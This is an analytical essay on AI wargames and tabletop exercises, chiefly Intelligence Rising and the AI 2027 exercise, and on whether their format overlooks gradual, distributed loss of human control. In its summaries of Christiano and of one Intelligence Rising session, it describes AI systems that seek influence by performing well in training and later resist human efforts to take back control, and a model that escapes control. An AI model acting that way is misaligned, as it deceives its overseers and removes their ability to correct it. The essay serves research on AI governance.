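# Decision-centred framing in AI wargames and role-play exercises

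## What AI wargames are and what kind of change they may leave out

In AI wargames, people play presidents, ministers and heads of AI companies, and decide turn by turn what they would do as AI becomes more capable. In a typical session, the player acting as president might have to decide whether to halt the deployment of a new AI system. The president answers yes or no on a specific date, and everyone in the room hears the answer.

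Change can also build up through many small decisions. For example, thousands of firms might each hand a little more of their work to AI every year, with one letting software screen job applicants and another letting it pick suppliers. Each step would make sense to the manager who took it, and none would be newsworthy. After twenty years, the combined effect might matter more than anything the president did, although nobody decided on it. This is much harder to play out with eight people in a room, so the format may favour stories in which a few decisions settle everything. Whether it does, and what a designer could do about it, are open questions.

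### The exercises and their vocabulary

NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Wargaming Handbook* defines a wargame as a representation of conflict or competition "in which people make decisions and respond to the consequences of those decisions". The conflict need not be military. Most AI wargames are role-plays, in which each player acts as a particular person or organisation would, given what that actor knows and wants. A tabletop exercise is a facilitated discussion, usually lasting a few hours, in which participants respond in role to a scenario. Organisers use "wargame", "tabletop exercise", "game" and "simulation" rather loosely, so the same event can go by several of these names.

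An invented example illustrates the other terms. The facilitator, who runs the exercise and describes the state of the world, hands the president a note saying that a company's newest model has broken into a hospital network. The note is an inject, meaning a new event or piece of information that players must respond to. The president orders the company to take the model offline, and the player running the company stalls. Determining what happens next is called adjudication. The facilitator may decide, the players may argue until they agree, or the group may use a rulebook, dice or a computer model. The loosest format, the seminar game, has no formal adjudication, and players only discuss what would probably follow. After the last turn, participants discuss and interpret what happened in a debrief.

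"AI wargame" can also mean a game in which language models play the sides or judge the moves. Matlin (2026) argues in *Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts* that such games should not inform policy without an auditable safety case. The exercises covered here have human players.

Intelligence Rising is probably the best known of them. Shahar Avin of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge conceived it after a three-person role-play in 2017, and a charity, Technology Strategy Roleplay, has overseen it since 2022. Players act as governments and technology firms racing towards very powerful AI. CSER's *Intelligence Rising* page lists its purposes as making such AI and its risks feel plausible, teaching lessons from AI governance, and studying how the players think. It also involves some persuasion. In TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses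 New Risks*, Ross Gruetzemacher, who moderated a session in Paris, said he hoped players would leave with "a more visceral sense of how fast things can go catastrophically wrong".

On its *About Us* page, the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind the scenario *AI 2027*, offers to run its tabletop exercise or let others run it. The exercise's purpose is closer to exploration. In announcing one session, the *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance invites players to build the most plausible branch of the future they can.

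The American research institute RAND has run hundreds of sessions, according to the page of its *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do almost any mental task as well as a person.) RAND mostly wants policy advice from them. Its *Infinite Potential* report on loss of control over AI draws on 26 games, the one on economic disruption also on 26, and the one on foreign exploitation of domestic unrest on seven. The first two reports share a scenario, so some games may be counted twice. The latest of these games took place in May 2026. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, July 2026) covers exercises that RAND Europe developed with the UK AI Security Institute and the Canadian institute Mila, and describes how senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France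 played Cabinet members in a cybersecurity crisis.

Governments have also held exercises. Canada's Privy Council Office and the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI) hosted a full-day scenarios exercise in spring 2025, and CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* based its advice to governments on it. Jake Sullivan, the US national security adviser under President Biden, told TIME that he started a planning process in 2022 in which officials played American and Chinese moves against each other in the White House Situation Room. D. Scott Phoenix made one of the larger games, The Endgame, for about forty players. According to *thoughts on ai safety megagame design*, he was about to present it to AI executives.

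Nearly all of these exercises are designed around powerful people making a series of choices. NATO Allied Command Transformation calls player decision-making the most important part of every wargame, and expects a good one to produce a narrative, a believable chain of actions and reactions. The result is decision-centred framing, which presents the future as the result of choices made by identifiable people or organisations at particular moments. Distributed drift, by contrast, is large change produced by many small, locally sensible adaptations, with no one choosing the result.

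Decision-centred framing is roughly right if the future of AI depends on the decisions of a handful of people. It becomes a bias if the format would produce the same sort of story about a world that was changing gradually without anyone deciding that it should. The claim that exercises have this bias is a hypothesis, and much of the case for it has to come from their rules, since the people who run them seldom discuss it.

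### Three accounts of failure by drift

People in AI safety have worried about drift before. The three accounts below all describe people losing control of the future without a decisive moment. They are arguments and stories rather than observations, and in each, people have more choice than the word "drift" suggests.

Christiano (2019) argues in *What failure looks like* that trial and error works well for goals that can be measured quickly, such as winning a vote or lowering the number of reported crimes. It works badly for goals that require understanding, such as actually preventing crime. Machine learning is trial and error on an enormous scale, so it widens the gap between how well we can pursue the two kinds of goal. People respond by giving AI systems proxies, which are measurable stand-ins for what they care about, such as profit for value to customers or a low number of complaints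 for safety. Enough pressure to improve a proxy makes it a poor measure of the real goal. Companies raise profits by manipulating their customers, and police forces make residents feel safe by hiding failures and suppressing complaints.

For a while people notice the problems and fix the proxies or ban the worst abuses. Eventually the system becomes too complicated for people to fix by reasoning alone. The repairs then also depend on trial and error aimed at another measurable target, so the same problem recurs in the repairs. Christiano thinks there may be no discrete point at which everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, partly because people really will get richer for a while.

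People make choices throughout this story. They pick each proxy and repair it, and Christiano expects that some states may slow down. But those states then fall behind economically and militarily, so their choice seems to change their own position more than the world's course.

The second half of Christiano's essay ends in a crisis rather than in drift. Some AI systems come to seek influence, since a system that seeks influence has good reason to perform well in training. They make themselves useful for as long as this gains them influence. Then, probably during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, automated systems fail in a cascade from which people cannot recover. A crisis exercise could represent that ending quite well. It would have more trouble with a quieter variant that Christiano also sketches. That variant still has a leader, a decision and a date, but when military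 leaders issue an order, nothing happens.

In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI risk, Christiano explained the same loss of control through delegation. Once people have handed their work to something like 100 billion AI workers, they have no other way to get it done, and the AI workers could stop them from taking it back. By then, almost everyone active in the world, counting the AIs that would make up the majority, would not want the change undone.

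*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes a scenario in which competition between firms leads to what Andrew Critch calls the Production Web ("multipolar" means that there are many powerful actors). Technology companies sell software that can do a manager's job, and firms that don't adopt it fall behind. The most automated firms trade increasingly with each other. One of them develops engineering software that can upgrade the management software, and within a few years most of these firms have replaced all their human workers, who receive generous retirement packages. Banks run by people are too slow for the firms, so they switch to digital currencies, and regulators lose the paper trail. Goods are so cheap that nobody can make a legal case that consumers have suffered. By the time people agree that the firms are working against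 their interests, people depend on them too much to stop them, and production gradually uses up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need to live.

Critch then varies the story. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, some banks automate along with everyone else and governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules boom, and the strict ones either loosen theirs or fall behind. Both end the same way as the original. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process because it continues if someone disrupts one participant, and it hardly matters who performs which step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up, and it makes little difference who is in front.

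Of the three accounts, this one comes closest to testing whether particular decisions matter, but the test is weak because Critch wrote all the endings. The retellings make it easier to imagine an outcome that would stay the same if the actors changed, but they aren't evidence that a real outcome would. The story may also look like drift partly because Critch tells it in broad outline. By the end the firms' facilities are "well-defended", so at some point a person or an AI system must have decided to defend them. A more detailed telling of the Production Web could include quite a few scenes that would suit a wargame.

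Human choices enter the scenario when firms buy the software, when countries relax their rules, and when governments leave the web running because they find that shutting it down would mean civil war. The last is clearly the kind of decision a president would make, but it comes very late.

Drift can also be fast. In a faster variant, automated trading organisations spread through the economy within months. Critch adds a story about two countries that each threaten annihilation if attacked, until a false alarm starts the war. Everyone dies, whether the retaliation comes from a machine or from a human officer following standing instructions. An exercise would naturally assign someone to play the officer, but the threats that made the false alarm so dangerous were in place long before the alarm.

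Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make the most general argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*. Economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well today, partly because people deliberately steer them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. They suspect the more important reason is that these systems cannot run without people. Around 60% of US GDP goes to labour, and consumer spending is around 70% of GDP. Governments need taxpayers, as well as soldiers and police, who could refuse orders. Ideas spread only through human minds. If AI does all this work more cheaply, these systems will no longer depend on people, and much of what makes them serve people will disappear.

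The closest thing to historical evidence for this argument is the rentier state, which gets its money from sources such as oil and tends to be less accountable to its citizens. It only partly supports the argument, because even an oil state needs people to staff its police.

People go along with this change mostly out of ordinary self-interest, and it can happen without any AI system plotting anything. Firms that keep close human oversight fall behind firms that don't. Even before a job is automated, the expectation that it soon will be adds to the pressure, because there is less reason to train people for it. People also turn to AI companions for patience and affection that they don't get from other people.

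Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one part of society to correct another only moves the problem. If a government taxed AI profits and paid everyone an income, for example, it would no longer need its citizens' taxes, and they would depend on it for the money they live on. This would shift power from citizens to the state. A player who introduced such a payment during an exercise would probably count it as a success, and the session might well end before the shift became visible.

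In this account, people still make choices when they vote, regulate, lobby or resist automation, but those who resist are eventually displaced by those who don't. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measures such as tracking how many major corporate decisions AI systems make and strengthening human control over institutions, but they concede that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

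### Choices and pivotal decisions

Drift, then, also consists of choices, such as a firm's choice to buy management software. For thinking about the future of AI, the pivotal decision is therefore a more useful concept than the distinction between decisions and drift. A decision is pivotal if choosing differently would have substantially changed the outcome.

If one firm in ten thousand refuses the software, its competitors take its customers and the economy ends up looking the same, though it would look very different if all ten thousand refused. Every firm has a choice, but no single firm's choice changes the outcome. The company that sells the software might be able to change it, and so might a government that taxes the software, so the same process can be drift to a manager and a policy question to a president. Critch's own remedy, reducing competitive pressure to a tolerable level, seems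 to need someone in a position to reduce it, and it's unclear whether any single actor is. Christiano's braking states suggest that one government would not be enough, though several acting together might be.

The timing of a decision also matters. An order to halt deployment could change the outcome while firms are still trying AI out, but could be useless once hospitals and banks can't open without it. An exercise that begins with the crisis may include the right people but give them the decision ten years too late.

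A choice can also end a game without being pivotal. In the Paris session of Intelligence Rising, as TIME reported it, one team deployed a powerful model without being sure that it was safe, and the model escaped human control and wiped out humanity. All the teams had been racing, which a story about one reckless team would leave out. Earlier in the game, in a turn when no team put anything into safety research, the moderator had warned that under such conditions a catastrophe was only a matter of time. If he was right, a more careful team would only have delayed it. He thought collaboration might save them, but no team could bring that about alone.

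The question to ask about an exercise is therefore whether any single choice, or any single role, could have changed the result. A role can matter even when no single choice does. For example, a president who spends a little more on safety every turn may change the ending, although no one budget does. In Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025), Gruetzemacher said that who holds power in the United States tends to be one of the biggest variables, which implies that one role matters a great deal. He may well be right, but when the players are a few governments and technology firms, one would expect the American government to have a large influence partly because of who was included.

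## Deciding whether role-play suits the question

Before anyone picks a cast, someone has to decide whether to hold a role-play at all. Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox (2020), in *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play*, their paper on Intelligence Rising, list five conditions that make a question suitable. They take three from Edward Parson's 1996 chapter *What Can You Learn from a Game?*:

- Key outcomes depend on the interacting decisions of several agents.
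- The options open to those agents are ambiguous or poorly known.
- Large numbers of complex organisations may have to work together.

They add two from Armstrong (2001), in *Role Playing*, a review of role-play as a way to forecast decisions:

- People expect large changes.
- The decision-makers are in conflict.

The reasoning behind the list is mostly practical. One expert can't think through how several parties with different aims will react to each other. If only small changes are likely, a forecaster can extrapolate from the past without a role-play. Avin and colleagues also think conflict pushes players towards ideas they wouldn't otherwise have had.

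Distributed drift meets all five conditions for role-play, just as dramatic confrontations can. In the scenario where competing firms hand their management over to software, the outcome depends on the interacting decisions of a great many agents, nobody knows all the options, the organisations involved are numerous and complex, the change is enormous, and the firms are rivals. Even the paper's examples of sudden technological change, the discovery of electricity and the invention of the web, transformed society through a very large number of separate decisions to adopt them.

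The conditions leave out how many agents there are and whether any one of them could change the result. In a game with eight seats, "several agents" therefore has to mean eight at most, and a designer will naturally give the seats to people with power. Avin and colleagues acknowledge a similar limitation, that the game focuses on powerful actors at the expense of viewpoints that highlight "systemic and emergent drivers". They think role-play could be adapted to show those too.

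### The assumption that decisions matter

In the *Strategic Wargaming Series Handbook*, a guide for staff at the US Army War College, Markley (2015) describes a wargame as essentially a tool for exploring and informing human decision-making. In *The Epistemology of War Gaming*, Robert Rubel (2006), who then chaired the wargaming department at the US Naval War College, counts knowledge from a game as valid if it helps people solve problems. That presupposes that decisions can shape the environment to some degree. If they couldn't, he writes, wargaming and every other aid to decision-making would be irrelevant.

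Rubel thinks decisions only partly determine outcomes. Thousands of chance events lie outside any commander's control, so a right decision can still fail, and a game can never truly predict what will happen. At best a game is "indicative", meaning it can point to possibilities and some potential links between cause and effect.

The presupposition that decisions matter is harmless for a navy planning a campaign, but it causes trouble when whether they matter is the open question. A ministry might commission a wargame because it believes that the future of AI depends on a few choices. The players make choices, the facilitator describes the consequences, and the report identifies the choices that determined the outcome. The report then looks like evidence for the ministry's belief, but the ministry built that belief into the exercise when it chose the method. Avin and colleagues hope that role-play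 can "identify critical decision points". It can perhaps identify which of the decisions on offer mattered most within the game, but it cannot by itself show that the future of AI depends on such decisions.

The Markley handbook gives a small example of this. Players often find that the game can't progress until they make a decision nobody anticipated, and the handbook treats this as a possible sign that the real world needs such a decision too. Sometimes it probably does, but an economy carries on without the kind of decision that a game needs before its next turn can start.

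If players tried very different strategies and kept arriving at the same ending, that would suggest that their choices didn't matter much, and Avin and colleagues mention looking for this kind of convergence. But someone has to decide what follows from each choice. In the early, unstructured versions of Intelligence Rising, according to Avin and colleagues, this depended heavily on the facilitator's own model of the world. A facilitator who thinks a president can halt AI will describe a halt that works, while one who thinks competition makes a halt futile will describe the laboratories moving abroad. In both cases the players learn what the facilitator believes, and anyone who wants to know whether a halt would work needs evidence from outside the game.

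### Training, forecasting and ranking risks

The best reply to the circularity argument is that a training exercise only has to prepare people for the choices they will face, not show that decisions matter. Fire drills are worth holding even if fires are rare, and nobody would use drill records to estimate fire deaths.

Avin and colleagues defend their game's fast timeline partly by arguing that if AI transforms society within decades, it becomes extremely important to prepare decision-makers for what they will have to decide. The argument is conditional, so the organisers don't need to show that the transformation will be fast, and they point out the game's bias towards a fast timeline in every debrief. In a more mundane example from Rubel, officials of a state emergency agency learned from a homeland security game that they have to formally request federal help in a disaster. That lesson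 was true and useful however unrealistic the game's disaster was.

Role-play can work as training, but someone still has to choose what to train for. If drift is a serious danger, the choices that matter may come long before any crisis, and a minister who has practised only for crises may have learned to wait for one. Rubel also notes that players tend to be more aggressive than they would be in reality, in part because no lives are at stake and they have no future to plan for after the last move. Such a game is poor practice for protecting anything that erodes slowly.

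Role-play seems to fail outright at ranking risks. Rubel describes a military organisation that tried to combine the results of many wargames by giving more weight to whatever came up most often. The system mostly recorded the comments of senior experts, and since the organisers kept inviting the same experts, it counted the same opinions repeatedly. He also imagines two games in which several ships of one type sink. In the second game, the umpires sank the ships on purpose to see how commanders handled the reports, so the repetition is not evidence that this type of ship is weak.

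An AI exercise could mislead in the same way. If an AI system escapes human control in twenty of thirty sessions, and people slowly lose influence over the economy in none, the tally may only reflect what the facilitators put into the injects. The tally would be a bad basis for dividing a research budget between the two dangers.

### How well role-play predicts decisions

Forecasting is more complicated, because there is good evidence that role-play can predict one kind of outcome, which is what the parties to a conflict will decide. J. Scott Armstrong of the Wharton School and Kesten Green of Monash University tested this by asking people to play the parties in real conflicts. The players interacted until they reached a decision, which was the forecast. It counted as correct if the real parties had decided the same thing.

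In five real situations that Armstrong reviewed, 56% of 143 role-play predictions were right, compared with 16% of 172 predictions by experts who simply gave their opinion. Green then compared role-play with game theory, the mathematical study of how parties should choose when each one's result depends on the others' choices. Armstrong (2002) reports in *Assessing Game Theory*, a commentary on that work, that where people with conflicting roles interacted, role-players were right 61% of the time and game theorists 28%, which was no better than chance.

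Perhaps Green had picked conflicts that didn't suit game theory. To check, Green (2004), in *Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement*, added three conflicts of types that game theory experts prefer to five from the earlier research. The new ones included an escalating international confrontation and a takeover battle in the telecommunications industry. Across all eight conflicts the gap remained:

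| Who made the forecasts | Number of forecasts | Correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 23 game theorists | 102 | 31% |
| Students using unaided judgement | 357 | 32% |
| Students role-playing the parties | 105 | 62% |

Green and Armstrong (2009), in *Role thinking*, found that people who thought about each party's position without acting it out still forecast badly. Any benefit from role-play therefore seems to come from the interaction.

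These results are impressive, but most of them come from two researchers who recommend the method. They also cover only eight conflicts, so a couple of unusual cases could move the average quite a lot, however many forecasts there are of each conflict. And although Armstrong advises choosing players who somewhat resemble the people they represent, Green's players were students. That makes their success more surprising, but it's hard to know whether students would also succeed in predicting what the head of an AI company would do in a situation with no precedent.

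The larger problem is that the experiments provide very little evidence about drift, because of how they define success. Every conflict in the sample ended in a decision that the researchers could check, which excluded changes that nobody decided on. The experiments also didn't test what happened after those decisions. Students might correctly predict that a telecommunications takeover will go through, but that wouldn't show whether a few companies would have ended up controlling the industry anyway.

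AI exercises also string many decisions together. A game of Intelligence Rising in 2020 had four to eight turns, each covering a year or two. If each turn had one crucial decision, and players had an independent 62% chance of getting each one right, they would get six in a row right about 6% of the time (0.62⁶). This is too pessimistic if some of the decisions hardly matter, since players could get those wrong and still arrive at roughly the right future. But the forecast's accuracy would then depend mostly on whatever was driving the change and little on the players' skill at predicting decisions.

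Questions about drift are often about a quantity, such as the share of company decisions that AI systems will make in 2040. Some evidence suggests that assigning roles affects such estimates too. *Wisdom of group forecasts* describes an experiment in which groups could adjust a statistical model's forecasts. People with assigned roles held to them strongly and agreed less with the group's consensus. Their groups also left more of the model's forecasts alone and made smaller changes to the rest. The effect might make a forecast better or worse.

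### What Levine and Schelling disagreed about

In 1964, researchers at RAND argued about the value of crisis games, in which players act out a confrontation between states. *Crisis games 27 years later* (Levine, Schelling and Jones, 1991) reprints a series of drafts that they circulated through RAND's internal mail that year. Robert Levine, whom RAND lists among the participants in a series of these games, was the sceptic. Thomas Schelling defended the games, as did William Jones, who had helped to run the series.

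Levine worried that playing through a plausible scenario would make it seem probable, because players would vividly experience one future and none of the alternatives. He also thought that games rest on invented history and "ersatz people", since players don't share the characteristics of the leaders they represent. And he expected readers to misuse the results. If a sentence in a report could pass for a confirmed policy conclusion, there was a good chance that someone would read it as one.

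Schelling's defence starts by defining a game narrowly, as having at least two separate centres of decision, neither of which knows what the other is planning. Such a game can produce bluffs, threats, misread signals and bargaining, which one person, or a team working together, can't. He compares the analyst to someone who has hidden a face in a drawing and can't judge how hard it is to find without showing the drawing to somebody else. In a later essay, which *Thomas Schelling* (2020) quotes, he says more generally that nobody can "draw up a list of things that would never occur to him".

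Jones answered the charge of invented history more modestly, suggesting that one start from today's newspapers and change only the equipment. He said this wasn't perfect, but that he could think of worse procedures.

Levine and Schelling could both be right, because Levine was mainly attacking the use of games as evidence, while Schelling was defending them as a source of surprises. RAND's history gives Levine some support. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021) recounts how RAND's mathematicians and social scientists ran separate Cold War games in the 1950s. The mathematicians were quick to launch nuclear weapons, while the social scientists held back. Someone who read about only one division's games would have formed a very lopsided idea of how a nuclear crisis unfolds.

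The game that the Japanese navy played before the Battle of Midway supports Schelling's side. According to Rubel, someone asked during play what would happen if American carriers ambushed the Japanese carriers while they were raiding the island. The planners seem to have ignored the question, which would have undermined a plan based on surprise, and the ambush then happened. That question was the most valuable result of the game, and its value did not depend on who won.

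Schelling's defence is less help with drift, however, because bluffs and misread signals play little part in accounts of it. Firms that automate because their competitors have done so are acting on a good understanding of each other's positions. Gradual change might still come up unexpectedly in a game, but only if a player or the facilitator happened to introduce it.

Cold War crises were also unusually well suited to games. *Crisis Games and RAND*, a 2007 blog post, points out that two adversaries mattered far more than anyone else, so the organisers could play all the other countries themselves. Time was short and the stakes were nuclear, so the highest leaders stepped in and ordinary policymaking was pushed aside. Decision-centred framing described these crises reasonably well. Using the same format for AI assumes that AI poses a similar problem, which is true for some questions.

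### A test for commissioners

Elizabeth Bartels, then a doctoral candidate at RAND's graduate school, advises the sponsors of wargames in War on the Rocks' *Getting the Most out of Your Wargame* (2016). She thinks that they work best on problems of human decision-making in conflict, particularly early on, when the nature of the problem is still unclear. If the answer that a sponsor wants is a number, she recommends another method. With the circularity problem added, her advice suggests four questions to ask before paying for a role-play:

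1. Is the answer something that a person or organisation would do, as opposed to a number or a trend?
2. Could the people whose choices would settle the answer fit in the room?
3. What evidence from outside the game suggests that a different choice would lead to a different outcome?
4. Will anyone use the result as a probability or to rank risks?

Role-play is well suited to working out how a government should respond if a foreign intelligence service steals an advanced AI model by copying its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The answer is a set of actions, such as warning allies, retaliating, or going public. The people choosing them would be the company's leadership, a few officials and the government behind the theft, which is few enough to play in one session. They have conflicting aims and keep secrets from each other, as Schelling's definition requires. Their choices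 also seem to matter, since a company that delays telling the government about the theft leaves it less time to respond. However, engineers would have to estimate how long the thieves would need to get the model running, and the session couldn't show whether theft is a bigger danger than anything else the government might prepare for.

Now suppose the government asks how human influence over the economy might erode. The answer is a trend over decades, and the people whose choices produce it include millions of managers, customers and voters, many of whom haven't started work yet. The government doesn't know whether any single choice would change the outcome. If it holds a role-play anyway, it will probably cast a president and a few chief executives, and so learn about the choices open to them rather than those of the wider population.

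It could still use role-play for a smaller part of the problem. For example, it might ask whether five finance ministers would agree to tax automated firms if each country could attract those firms by staying out. That is a conflict between a few parties that ends in a decision, the kind of case where Green's students did well. But an agreement between the ministers wouldn't show whether the tax would leave people with any more influence.

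## Roles, turns and permitted actions in Intelligence Rising and the AI 2027 exercise

Intelligence Rising has roughly the cast a government would pick by default, with heads of state, defence ministers and technology executives. The AI Futures Project's exercise has a similar cast. The rules of both also fix how much time passes between decisions, what players may attempt and when the game ends. These rules probably affect which stories a session can produce as much as the cast does.

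### Versions of Intelligence Rising

*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) traces Intelligence Rising to July 2017, when Avin tried an AI role-play with Owen Cotton-Barratt and Michael Page of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. For the next two years the game was free-form. Players chose their own roles and could attempt any action, and the facilitator decided the outcome. Over about 30 games, Avin and colleagues tried roles in health ministries, diplomatic services, universities, advocacy groups and the United Nations.

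In September 2019 a larger group of designers spent five days turning this into a tabletop game with fixed teams, numbered resources and a chart of possible AI technologies. When they moved the game online because of the pandemic, they simplified the chart and added conditions for winning and losing. They resumed in-person games in 2022 but kept the online rules, with players following the game on laptops and phones.

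A complete rulebook doesn't seem to be public. The fullest public statement of the rules is *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, an undated set of slides for players, which appears to match the online version. Together with the designers' papers, it gives a fair idea of how the game changed:

| | Free-form, 2017–2019 | Tabletop, from 2019 | Online rules, from 2020 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who acts | Whoever the players want to be | Two states and two technology firms | Two states and two technology firms |
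| Actions | Anything | Two policy actions per team each turn, plus research | Two policy actions per team each turn, plus research |
| Technology | The facilitator decides what is possible | A branching tree | Two lanes, each with several levels |
| Harm to society | The facilitator describes it | A "world chaos" score | A global stability score and a set of "concerns" |
| Ending | Usually the arrival of very powerful AI | No formal conditions for winning | One team wins or everyone loses |

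In 2023 the designers added a "policy tree", based on newer research on governing the most advanced AI. Judging by its name, it seems to be a menu on which some policies unlock others, as the technologies do. The designers seem to have published almost nothing else about it, and they left the games that used it out of their study of 43 sessions. The tree could matter quite a lot for slow change, because a menu might prompt players to try gradual measures they wouldn't have thought of, or it might limit them to the listed options.

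In March 2025, Axios reported that players sat around a table with cards and dice. Teams could play OpenAI or DeepSeek, and a large group could add a team for Google or another technology company. A full game took four to five hours, and a shortened one took about three.

### One turn, step by step

Under the online rules in the slides, the teams are the United States, China, Tencent and Alphabet. Most sessions have eight to twelve players, so each team has two or three. In the tabletop version, each state had a president and a defence minister, and each firm had a chief executive and a head of its AI laboratory. A round takes about half an hour and, according to CSER, represents two years.

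The facilitator opens the round by describing the state of the world. In an invented example, news stories written by AI have just disrupted an election. The teams then negotiate. The American players might offer Alphabet public money to delay its next model, while the Chinese players might propose a joint safety project that they may not intend to carry out.

Each team then chooses two policy actions, at least one of which must be public. Players can write down whatever they want to attempt, but they need resources to do it. The four resources are hard power for military action, soft power for influencing opinion and making laws, cyber power for hacking and defending against it, and a budget. The American team announces a licensing law for AI companies, which draws on its soft power, and secretly breaks into Tencent's network.

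Separately, every team assigns its researchers, which the rules call AI talent, to investigate basic technologies or turn technologies it already has into products and capabilities. In the slides' example, a team that develops a general language model gains a unit of talent. It can then build a text-completion product, worth a unit of budget, or automated propaganda, worth a unit of soft power.

Teams commit to their choices before learning what the others chose. The facilitator then resolves all the choices at once with six-sided dice, and a 5 or a 6 counts as a success. In the 2020 version, a research project got one die for each unit of talent working on it. If one success is enough, a project with *n* dice succeeds with probability 1 − (2/3)ⁿ, which is 33% for one die, 70% for three and 91% for six. The facilitator reports secret results in private and includes the public ones in the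 next description of the world.

The technology tree has four levels, and the top level leads to two systems that can end the game. One is AGI, which here means a single system that pursues goals. The other is comprehensive AI services (CAIS), a large collection of more specialised systems. A team that completes either one safely wins. A final roll determines whether the system is safe, with better odds if players have worked on safety, although the facilitators have differed in how they settle this. Everyone loses if the system is unsafe or if global stability reaches zero. A team can also win without either system by keeping one of its powers or its budget three points above the next-highest team's for a full turn.

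### What these rules do to the story

Only the four teams can act, so the facilitator has to supply anything that the rest of the world does. In their 2024 preprint, Gruetzemacher, Avin, Fox and Saeri describe an election every two turns, to match the four-year American presidential term, and start-ups that appear as "shock events". Voters and entrepreneurs therefore affect the game only through the facilitator's injects. A player can respond to a new company but can't play its founder or one of the customers who make it grow.

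The open-ended actions are the most flexible part of the rules. A president can try to tax automation, reform the schools or fund trade unions, even if the technology tree doesn't include these policies. But each team has only two actions per turn, which Gruetzemacher and colleagues say creates an "attention economy". A team that uses one to retrain clerks can't use it to respond to a cyberattack. Players will probably neglect slow problems in favour of urgent ones. Real governments do the same, so it's hard to call this a distortion.

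Two-year turns should make slow change easier to represent, because a lot can build up between one decision and the next. But players learn about those two years only from a brief description, and the facilitator has to choose what goes into it. The facilitator will certainly mention a war, but probably not that a further two per cent of firms now let software choose their suppliers.

The dice favour sudden turning points. Suppose that a team attempts something with a single die. It succeeds or fails completely, and either result can send the story in a new direction. If ten thousand firms each had the same one-in-three chance of adopting a technology, and each decided independently, almost every repetition would end with between 3,200 and 3,500 adopters. Nobody would experience that as a dramatic moment. (Real firms copy each other, so the totals would vary more than this, but still much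 less than a single roll does.)

Secrecy has a similar effect. Players can run hidden projects, spy on each other and expose secrets, and when they discover a secret they have someone to accuse. But firms advertise their delegation of ordinary work, so it needs no secrecy.

The research rules are a partial exception to this. Players have to assign all of their talent every turn, so a team can't slow down by leaving its researchers idle. The teams also commit without seeing each other's choices, so each may add researchers to a risky technology because it expects the others to do so, and the result can be a race that none of them wanted. The game represents this small-scale version of distributed drift well. With only four teams, though, a single team that refuses to race can make a large difference, which isn't true of one firm among thousands.

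The winning conditions push the story towards a contest, because the game is won when one team gets far ahead of the others or somebody completes a transformative technology. Under the rules in the slides, no team wins if people slowly lose influence, as *Gradual Disempowerment* describes, and this counts as a loss only if stability falls to zero or someone builds an unsafe system. Otherwise, the game would continue until something else ended it.

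### The accelerated timeline

A game usually spans ten to fourteen years, during which AI can advance from today's systems to ones that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. Avin and colleagues acknowledged in 2020 that such rapid progress is "in no way certain", but they assumed it partly to prepare decision-makers in case it happens. They also had practical reasons, since they couldn't run a realistic role-play set in the politics of 2050 or 2100, role-play works best when effects are large and uncertain, and a fast timeline makes the setting more engaging and dramatic.

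The difficulty of setting a game in 2100 is a good reason. A player can imitate an American president from recent examples, but nobody knows what the office will be like at the end of the century, or whether it will exist. The appeal to drama is more worrying. Gradual changes tend to be undramatic, so a designer who picks the more dramatic setting will often leave them out, even without meaning to.

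Rapid technological progress doesn't by itself rule out drift, as Critch's faster variant of the Production Web illustrates. But institutions often change more slowly than technology. A firm can buy a new AI system in an afternoon, while the last employees who remember how to do the work without it may not retire for fifteen years. If institutions respond slowly to fast-moving technology, much of their response will come after the game ends.

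This also depends on where the game stops. The free-form version typically continued until very powerful AI emerged, and under the later rules a team wins by developing it safely. That ending suits a story about a race, but it may come near the start of a story about handing work over to AI, because people will want to use a safe and capable system for more and more things.

In 2020 the designers were also exploring versions with less dramatic changes. Science 2030, a later game about the next five years of AI in scientific research, may go in this direction. Technology Strategy Roleplay, Google DeepMind and the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency presented it in June 2026, in the session that became SXSW London's *Decision-Making at the Edge* (2026). Its subject is less apocalyptic, but five years leaves even less time for gradual change.

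### Where slow change goes

Slow change comes up in Intelligence Rising mainly in the facilitator's descriptions of the world. Avin and colleagues reproduce one from the end of a free-form game in Cambridge, in which three people played the presidents of the United States, China and the European Union. By 2035 unemployment has reached 17.1%, but most people are content because of a universal basic income and other social services. Someone has reportedly developed AGI, and sources' confidence in its safety ranges from 25% to 75%. China is about to send the first 10,000 citizens to a city on Mars.

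The first half of this is very close to what worries Kulveit and colleagues, but in the game it takes up two sentences and sounds like good news. The players could have investigated it with another turn, but the description includes only the result, not which employers stopped hiring or in what order.

The tabletop version also had a score for "world chaos", meant to capture various harmful side effects of AI. These included quite diffuse harms, such as the possibility that excitement about AI might distract governments from inequality or climate change, where losses build up through neglect. But because a single score covered all these harms, players who saw it rise couldn't tell whether the cause was neglect or rioting.

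The global stability score in the slides looks like the same idea in reverse. Of all the rules, it comes closest to allowing an ending by drift, since the score could fall one point at a time until everyone loses, without any single step being decisive. It would reflect drift that makes the world turbulent, but calm drift, like that of the contented unemployed of 2035, would presumably leave the score unchanged.

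The online rules add "concerns", a set of harmful consequences of AI applications that players may be able to mitigate. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say they designed the game so that companies race ahead and generate concerns for governments to deal with, unless governments regulate or plan ahead. This is a reasonable way to represent regulators who always lag behind companies, but it also partly explains why governments fell behind in most of the 43 games.

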